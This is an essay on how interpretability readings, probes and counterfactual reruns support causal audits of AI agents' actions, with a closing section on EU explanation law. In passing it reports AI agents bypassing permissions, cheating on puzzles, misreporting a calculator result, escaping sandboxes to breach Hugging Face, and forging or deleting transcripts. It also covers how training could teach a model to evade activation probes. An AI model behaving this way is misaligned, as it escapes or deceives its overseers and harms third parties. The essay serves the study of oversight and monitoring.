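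The figure depends heavily on how the study classifies a few verbs. Its codebook puts "encodes" and "represents" on the top rung, with counterfactual claims. But the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which is what many researchers mean by it.

Only 36 of the claims rested on observational methods such as probing, and at least 23 of these (64%) had top-rung wording. This is probably the closest published figure for how often researchers present a reading as a cause. The true share could be much lower, because top-rung wording includes saying that a model "encodes" something as well as saying that a feature "controls" a behaviour.

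Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figures with human oversight, and seven models then rated the same claims using the same codebook. Their estimates of the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. All seven agreed on whether a claim was overstated only 48% of the time. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rating. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

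In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions that an experiment needs to support a causal claim, such as that a patch does not work through a dormant pathway. None had a section on such assumptions. Five offered a measure such as the size of a patch's effect as causal support without stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. The two that did not were both studies of how interpretability methods fail.

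Of a further 30 papers, between 19 and 26 made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between coders. They also report that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have seen one. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field. Many of the papers intervened on a model, so the survey is better evidence of overstated interventions than of readings taken for causes.

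The principle isn't controversial. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. It is unknown how consistently researchers follow the principle when they describe their own results.

### A monitor for an agent's tool calls

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) is an example of a paper that is hard to score. Tatsat and Shater, who work at the bank Barclays, built a monitor that reads a model's activations before each step of an agent's run. Linear probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder predict whether the step needs a tool and how risky the next tool call is. According to the abstract, the monitor helps "surface deeper causes of agent failure", and the paper recommends it for root-cause analysis.

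To test which features mattered, they set some of them to zero and ran the probe again. They did not run the language model again. If z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its weight in the probe, removing a set S of features changes the probe's log-odds by

−Σ_{i∈S} w_i z_i

Anyone with the probe's weights and the feature strengths can calculate how removing features changes the probe's prediction, without running the language model. Removing ten features reversed the prediction on four of ten steps for GPT-OSS-20B, while removing 200 reversed it on only one of ten for Gemma 3 27B. These results show which features the probe relies on but can't show which ones the agent relies on. Tatsat and Shater say so explicitly and leave interventions on the model's own behaviour to future work.

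The probe may mostly detect what the task requires, not what the agent is about to do. Its training labels record whether the correct next action in the dataset was a tool call, not whether the model made one. On held-out steps that needed a tool, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B detected the need 74% of the time. The researchers also compared the probe with the agent's actual behaviour. The agent failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe had signalled "tool needed" before about 75% of those failures. The signal was therefore about as likely before a missed call as before other steps that needed a tool, which supports this interpretation if the two sets of steps are comparable.

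This makes it a reasonable way to alert an operator to missed tool calls, but it doesn't explain why the agent missed them. In each correctly flagged failure, the need for a tool was decodable, and the agent still didn't call one.

A coder who read only the abstract would probably record a causal claim and miss the clear disclaimer in the methods. Supporting the causal claim would require an experiment like the one by Gong and colleagues, who changed the activations and counted the model's tool calls.

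### What a random network can produce

Tatsat and Shater found that a probe on the raw activations predicted better than sparse features on held-out data from the same source, but they prefer the features because people can inspect them. The features that best predicted whether a tool was needed had automatically written labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language".

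Such a label can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Labels for the resulting features could score surprisingly close to those for a fully trained model. One proposed reason is that text already has a sparse structure and a random network largely preserves it. For example, if the word "log" enters the network as a distinctive vector, the later layers will probably produce a distinctive vector too, and an autoencoder may turn it into a feature that a labeller correctly calls "log files". A high score is evidence of learned processing only if it is clearly higher than a random network's.

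The choice of autoencoder also affects what an auditor finds. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Searching through many features also risks finding links that are only chance. If an investigator tests 65,000 features for a link with deletion, and each unrelated feature has a one in a thousand chance of passing the test, the investigator should expect about 65 false hits. Neuroscientists demonstrated the same problem in 2009 by scanning a dead salmon. The scan showed apparent brain activity, which disappeared once they corrected for the number of places tested.

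### CHIVE: predicting what a prompt edit will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closest to a direct measurement. They tested whether reading a model's activations helps an investigator distinguish the cause of a behaviour from something merely present, but they didn't count mistaken explanations. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds and investigates behaviours automatically.

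1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and about 9% involve system prompts or tools.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. An investigator agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model gives 30 new answers, and another model uses the fixed question to measure how often the behaviour now occurs.
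4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers discard poorly supported cases.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong. With all the surrounding code removed, the error rate was 93%. The parameter names were a cause of the error, and the surrounding code wasn't needed to produce it.

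The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, counting a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they came from hypotheses the investigator had thought worth testing.

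A predictor agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times to read the target's activations: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None could change a prompt or an activation, because then they could have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

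| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools significantly lowered Gemini's. When the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, with Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the scores differed from the transcript-only score by −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with its reasoning on or off, and with the claims they had filtered out as vague, confounded or hard to reproduce. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight didn't help either.

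### Why the readings did not help

The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but they almost never connected the two. The NLA descriptions that the predictor read explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims about Gemma.

Weaker hints were more common. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found at least one supporting hint for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Suppose half of an investigator's hypotheses are true. If the investigator accepts every hypothesis that has a supporting hint, the share of accepted hypotheses that are wrong is

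0.30 / (0.30 + 0.47) ≈ 39%

If only a quarter of the hypotheses are true, the share rises to about 66%. These figures give an idea of the risk of treating a suggestive reading as proof. They aren't error rates for real audits, where the hypotheses and readings would differ, and a factor in a "false" claim could still be a cause with a backup.

The hints also added almost nothing to the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions changed the score by 0.001.

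In one example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name came from the default setting of a different tool. It appeared nowhere else in the prompt, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers changed that default. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. The model may well have encoded that association, but when the predictor was given the descriptions, its probability that the default mattered fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

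Sometimes a reading did help the predictor. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit specified that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA descriptions suggested that Gemma was distinguishing models that can write text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly became more doubtful that the edit would work.

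However, inferences from a missing signal were often wrong. With the NLA, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did, because it predicted too often that an edit would have no effect.

### The counterfactual behind a reassuring claim

In an accompanying post, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), the researchers consider a recent system card's claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that the claim, though it sounds like a report of what the model believed, is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that belief. The full argument has five steps.

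| Step | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The activations carried the idea "legitimate strategy" | The tool made it up |
| This was the model's view of its own action | It reflected how the surrounding text described the action |
| The model held this view when it chose the bypass | It formed the view afterwards, while justifying what it had done |
| It would not have bypassed the permissions without this view | It would have done so anyway to finish the task |
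| It will therefore respect restrictions that it recognises as genuine | The view mattered in this case but not in others |

A reading can support the claim that the idea was present, and a reading from before the action can help show that the idea came first. The researchers note that investigators often take readings after the model has acted. But the reassurance depends on what the model would have done if it had considered the bypass illegitimate, which no reading shows.

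To test whether the model's view of the restriction led it to bypass the permissions, an investigator could add a note to the environment saying that the restriction is deliberate and has no exceptions. Suppose the model bypasses the permissions in 40% of reruns without the note. If the rate with the note is 38%, even though the model now calls the bypass forbidden, its original view made little difference. If the rate drops to 2%, the view may have mattered, but the model may also have obeyed the note as a new order. The researchers acknowledge that a clean experiment is often hard to design.

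The other example is alarming rather than reassuring. If a system card says that a model knew its clean-up code concealed misbehaviour, readers will probably infer that the model wrote the code to conceal it. But the model, like the agent whose log recorded its own errors, may have had this reason and still written the code for a different one.

The researchers add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, it's usually impossible to tell how much the tool contributed.

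### Readings that were checked: the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Investigators can also treat a reading as a hypothesis and test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and in related experiments.

| Behaviour | What the NLA descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | It took the user for a native Russian speaker | Training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers |
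| The model reported 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492 | It had already worked out the answer while reading the question | An attribution graph showed more attention to its own answer than to the calculator's |
| Asked for an odd number, it gave an even one after seeing that even numbers earned a reward | It knew about the reward | Steering its representation from "reward" to "penalty" made odd numbers more common |

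Only the even-number case, a toy experiment, includes an intervention on the model. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and added the vector at a single token. This raised the rate of odd answers more than a random vector did. The faulty training data makes the explanation of the Russian answer credible, but retraining without that data would be a stronger test. For the calculator case, an investigator could test the explanation with a sum too hard for the model to do without a tool.

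The calculator case also shows why timing matters. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA was needed to produce such hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, leaving out the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour and both models, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if good guesses are this easy to get, the hard part of an investigation is working out which one is right.

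### A benchmark on which NLAs helped

NLAs did better on an automated benchmark in which auditing agents had to find the root cause of a model's odd behaviour. The model was the one that had recommended chocolate for soup, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an NLA could succeed even without access to the training data, and that the NLA also improved results when agents had all the data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, they did well by searching, and the NLA didn't improve their results.

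However, an agent could win by showing that the model contained information about the biases, for example by finding activations that represented the model's own behaviour as a case of them. This finding describes what the model represents, but it counts as the root cause here because the researchers had trained the model to act on that information. If the model's training history were unknown, the same finding would not establish why it acted.

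Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such tools do better on specially trained models because narrow training can leave traces an auditor can look for. These traces are out of place in the prompt, like a reference to reward models in the middle of a recipe, but the causes in CHIVE were usually ordinary parts of the prompt, like the name of a parameter.

### Why harder cases may differ

CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. The researchers think more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations that the tools could read more easily. Investigators also tend to report unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average reading in the test. Even so, the researchers don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on simple behaviours with checkable causes,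 and they recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

One of the researchers gives a further reason in a comment on a forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Every question in CHIVE can be answered by editing the prompt, which favours methods that study only inputs and outputs. The researcher expects interpretability to be most useful where such methods struggle. For instance, a model may refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test, and it's very hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone.

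That argument is plausible, but CHIVE can't test it, and a wrong reading would be harder to catch in those cases. Investigators can still intervene on the activations, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the suspicion of being tested. CHIVE didn't allow interventions, so its negative result isn't evidence against using a reading to find a suspicion and then steering to test whether it affects the model's behavior.

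## Which explanation an audit of an action needs

How strong an explanation has to be depends on what someone will do with it. CHIVE's readings didn't help anyone predict the effect of a prompt edit, but similar readings might be good enough to justify stopping an agent before it deletes a file.

| Decision | Weakest explanation that suffices | Test that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm during a run | None, only a signal that predicts harmful actions | Rates of detection and false alarm on recent, unfamiliar runs |
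| Choose a fix | What would have stopped the action | Reruns with the fix in place |
| Judge whether the agent knew | The information was present before the action, in a form the model uses | A validated reading from before the action, and a separate test of use |
| Predict behaviour elsewhere | A motive or rule that holds across situations | New scenarios in which rival explanations predict different actions |
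| Find the cause in training | A difference in training that changes the behaviour | Copies of the model trained with and without the suspected data |
| Answer an affected person | Which facts about the person would have changed the outcome | Reruns with those facts changed |

An auditor can raise an alarm or judge what an agent knew mostly from a representation reading. The other four decisions depend on what would happen under different conditions, though some need less causal detail than others. For example, if an agent given a list of protected files deletes none of them in 300 reruns, the true rate of deletion in that situation is probably below 1%, and the company can adopt the list without knowing why the agent deleted the log.

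Predicting what a model will do in other situations takes more than knowing what it represents. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats on puzzles and is very hard to stop by prompting, but that most of the cheating disappears when the model plays against a human. Cheating that continued against a human would be more worrying. An auditor who knew for certain that the model represented "this is cheating" during a puzzle still wouldn't know from that whether it would cheat against a human.

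### Readings as an alarm

A monitor only has to predict harmful actions well enough for someone to step in. It doesn't have to identify what causes them, just as a sailor can use a falling barometer to decide whether to leave port even though the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Whoever stops the run does rely on the causal claim that stopping it will prevent the harm, but that claim is about the effect of stopping, not the agent's reasons.

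Even predicting harmful actions is hard, because they are rare. Suppose 10 in every million steps are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the harmless steps. For every million steps, it will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a second model reviews these alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms will reach a person.

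Companies use this layered design. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built monitors that begin with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of papers from January 2026. Those monitors are meant to detect people misusing a model, not misaligned models. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) worked more than 1% of the time against every method.

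An alarm may not need activations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a security benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

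A probe is worth adding to a text monitor if it catches cases that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and the probe misses 50%. If their errors are independent, together they will miss only 10%. But if the probe mostly detects what is obvious from the text, they could still miss 20%. This is a practical reason to compare every probe with a text-only baseline.

### Changed conditions and training pressure

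A predictive signal can stop predicting when conditions change. Henry cites a 2021 finding about BERT, an early language model, in which a neuron that seemed to encode one simple concept showed a different pattern on another dataset. Google DeepMind's researchers hoped that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, because people can interpret the features, but they report that this hope was largely wrong. However, a model doesn't necessarily use the features that people can interpret, so the result doesn't show whether signals with a proven causal role would do better.

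A company can keep testing its probe on recent incidents as a precaution, but there may be few of them. If it has seen five harmful actions of a new type and the probe caught all five, the probe may still miss many such actions. A probe that catches only 55% of them would catch all five about one time in 20.

Causal evidence gives some reason to expect a signal to keep working, at least where the same mechanism produces the action, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The tool-call vector lost much of its effect in long customer-service conversations, so an investigator has to retest causal findings in new settings too.

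Training can be a worse problem than changed conditions. Suppose a developer penalises the probe's output during training, so that the model's reward is

R = T − λp

where T is the score on the task, p is the probability of a harmful action according to the probe, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can raise R by giving up the harmful action. It can also raise R by encoding the same plan in a way that the probe doesn't detect, which may cost it nothing on the task. Henry reports that Bailey et al. managed to reduce a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over training. The misuse monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are little guide here, since *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that neither project addressed probe evasion learned through reinforcement.

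Even without an explicit penalty on the signal, a company that trains ten versions of a model and always releases the one with the lowest readings selects for low readings as well as good behaviour. A reading is therefore enough for monitoring as long as somebody keeps checking its predictions and nobody uses it to train or choose models. If a company can't promise that, it should also check after each round of training whether changing the signal still changes the action. If it no longer does, that would be a reason to build a new probe, but it wouldn't prove evasion, because steering can fail for other reasons.

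### The case for always finding the cause

One could argue that every audit needs a causal account. People audit actions to decide what to do, and deciding well requires comparing what would happen under each option. A reading describes only the run that took place, so on this view it can't support that comparison by itself.

This is convincing for a company that is choosing a fix or deciding whether to give the model other work, but a causal account can take more work than it is worth. Detecting an edit that halves a 13% deletion rate took about 320 continuations of each version. Testing six edits against an unchanged baseline would therefore take 2,240 continuations, and doing so for all 18 daily alarms in the monitoring example would take about 40,000 a day. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats forensics as labour-intensive work for the most suspicious incidents, which is feasible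 only if the monitor raises few false alarms. The company can also skip the investigation if it would do the same thing under every plausible explanation, as with keeping a copy of the log.

A causal account may also be impossible to get. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but couldn't query the main model involved, a research model which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. The transcripts weren't fully reliable, because the agents had looked for ways to forge, edit or delete them. METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

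Henry takes the incident as an argument for reading models' internal states. But an investigator who can't rerun the model can't read its activations either, unless someone recorded them at the time. For a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation, at two bytes per number, recording every layer would take nearly a megabyte per token, or about a terabyte for a run of a million tokens. Saving a few probe outputs per token would take far less space, but it would limit the later investigation to questions that somebody thought of in advance. Henry also suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations as a proxy. This could show what a model might pick up from the text, but not what the original model did pick up.

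The argument has a different problem when the audit has to judge what the agent knew. Suppose reruns show that the agent deleted the log because of its size. The agent may still have known that the operator would object. If it did, the deletion was misalignment and not a mistake, even if the knowledge had no effect on what the agent did, so asking whether the knowledge caused the deletion would be the wrong test. Similarly, a driver who knows that the brakes are faulty is still at fault for driving, even though the brakes weren't the reason for the trip.

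A reading from before the action is the right sort of evidence for this question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs this way to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested. Interventions can still show that the model can use the information somewhere. For example, an investigator could change what the agent knows about the operator's wishes and see whether its final report becomes more apologetic. If it does, the agent can take those wishes into account, but they may not have affected the deletion.

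### What a replay requires

The company has to prepare for a causal audit before anything goes wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the transcript of the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum to keep. A thorough company would also keep the exact prompt that the harness sent at each step, the versions of the harness and the model, the model's weights, the sampling settings and the state of any random-number generator in the environment. A customer that accesses the model only through a provider can't save the weights, so it needs the provider to agree to keep that version of the model available.

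The company should store all this where the agent can't change it, because an investigator who had relied on the deleted audit log would have nothing to examine.

An agent may also have used live services that the investigator can't rewind or shouldn't touch again. The same post suggests having a language model simulate the results of tool calls. In the audit-log case, the investigator could replay the backup service's recorded replies and use a simulator only when a rerun makes a new request. They should first run the unchanged transcript in the simulation. If the agent deletes the log in 13% of runs on a restored copy of the server but in 40% of simulated runs, the simulation has changed the behaviour they want to explain.

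Every edit needs a matched control, because adding any text can change what an agent does. The results below for the audit log are invented, with each version rerun 320 times from the start of the task.

| Version | Runs in which the agent deleted the file |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42 (13%) |
| An irrelevant note of the same length in the directory | 40 (13%) |
| A video cache of the same size in place of the log | 3 (1%) |
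| A note saying that the operator has a copy of the log | 45 (14%) |
| A note saying that this is the only copy | 5 (2%) |

The video cache shows that size alone doesn't explain the deletions. The agent deleted the log about as often when the operator had a copy, which counts against a wish to destroy the record, but much less often when it learned that no other copy existed. These results fit an agent that thought the log was expendable, and a written retention policy should help. However, the agent may have read "this is the only copy" as a hint to leave the file alone, in which case it could have misread the original instruction instead. Testing the agent with a note that the log is the only copy but is no longer needed would help separate these explanations.

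The investigator should also test whether the activation readings contributed to the explanation. Before the reruns, one person could predict the five rates from the transcript alone, and another from the transcript and the readings. If their predictions are equally good, the investigator has no reason to credit the readings with the explanation in the final report, even if the readings are consistent with it.

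The wording of that report should follow from the tests.

| Evidence in the audit-log case | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe detects "audit log" just before the delete command | The activations carried information about the kind of file |
| Pushing the activations away from "audit log" makes deletion rarer, and a random push doesn't | This signal can affect whether the agent deletes |
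| Swapping in a video cache cuts deletions from 13% to 1% | The kind of file probably made the difference in this deletion |
| Deletion is as common when the operator has a copy | The evidence is against a wish to destroy the record |
| No tests on other tasks | Nothing yet about how the agent treats records elsewhere |

The table omits the claim "The agent knew the operator would object" because none of these tests addresses it. To test it, the investigator would need a probe for the operator's wishes, trained on cases where those wishes and the kind of file vary independently.

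### What European law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, are relevant to such explanations. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is shorter for deaths and the most disruptive incidents.

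The causal link in Article 73 is between the AI system and the harm, so a transcript that shows the agent running the delete command could establish it without any finding about the agent's internal states or reasons. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. A causal account is much more useful for this than a reading. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Reruns on a saved copy should avoid that problem, but retraining the only copy of the model would not.

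Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a company or public body makes about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output, in areas such as employment and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A probe reading would provide neither explanation. A causal account could help identify the main elements, but the company would also have to explain what its staff did with the output.

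Under the Act as adopted, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the core high-risk rules for uses such as employment and credit until December 2027 at the latest. A delay in classifying systems as high-risk would in practice delay these two duties too, so a company would need to check the current text before relying on the August date. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, and has applied since August 2025.

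The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contains a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025. The case began when a customer couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible.

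The Court suggested that a company could tell a customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It didn't require the company to hand over its algorithm, which the customer would rarely understand. The suggested explanation is close to a causal account of the decision, and the company could produce it by rerunning the model with changed data. If a language model refuses a customer in 70% of reruns with their real income and 20% with an income €500 a month higher, the company can state both figures. Showing that the model encoded the customer's income would not be enough.

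The word "actually" could cause problems for companies that use language models. A company might explain a decision by listing the criteria in its prompt, such as income and payment history, when the customer's name also influenced the result. Rerunning the model with only the name changed could reveal this. It's less clear how a court would treat a decision that varies between runs, since the case concerned a credit score.

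Neither law is likely to give anyone a right to an explanation of why the agent deleted the log. A server-maintenance agent usually isn't a high-risk system, and the deletion wasn't a decision about a person. The company would investigate for its own reasons or because a contract required it.

### What the laboratories are working on

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term project to decompose models into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial shift over the previous year towards work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The team now prioritises monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

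One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason is that there are more incidents to investigate. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". Internal readings directly address what the model was thinking, but finding out which factors drove its decisions requires interventions.

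If a model's reasoning became less informative, causal audits would also become harder, because investigators use that reasoning to form hypotheses. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a monitor that could correctly answer every yes-or-no question about a model wouldn't replace readable reasoning, since investigators would still have to think of the right questions. Internal readings could suggest some of those questions, even if they can't confirm the answers.

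Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a safety problem and measure progress on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error without knowing what level of error would make the autoencoders useful. It says it learned far more from trying them on concrete tasks.

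They also recommend starting with the simplest methods and developing more complex ones only when those fail. Google DeepMind's examples of simple methods are prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by one of the team's researchers, supports this with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. For audits, CHIVE's prediction task is a natural proxy because it rewards a tool for finding causes rather than producing plausible descriptions.

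Some researchers think this programme gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once interpretability has to compete with methods that study only inputs and outputs, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It criticises NLAs on both counts, partly because a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a description. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects more broadly that researchers rarely know in advance how an important discovery will be useful.

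An auditor who has to choose a fix this month can't wait for a complete understanding of the model, and often doesn't need one because they can rerun the model. The critics' argument is stronger when reruns are impossible or unrealistic, because the auditor then needs to know much more about how the model works to interpret the internal evidence.
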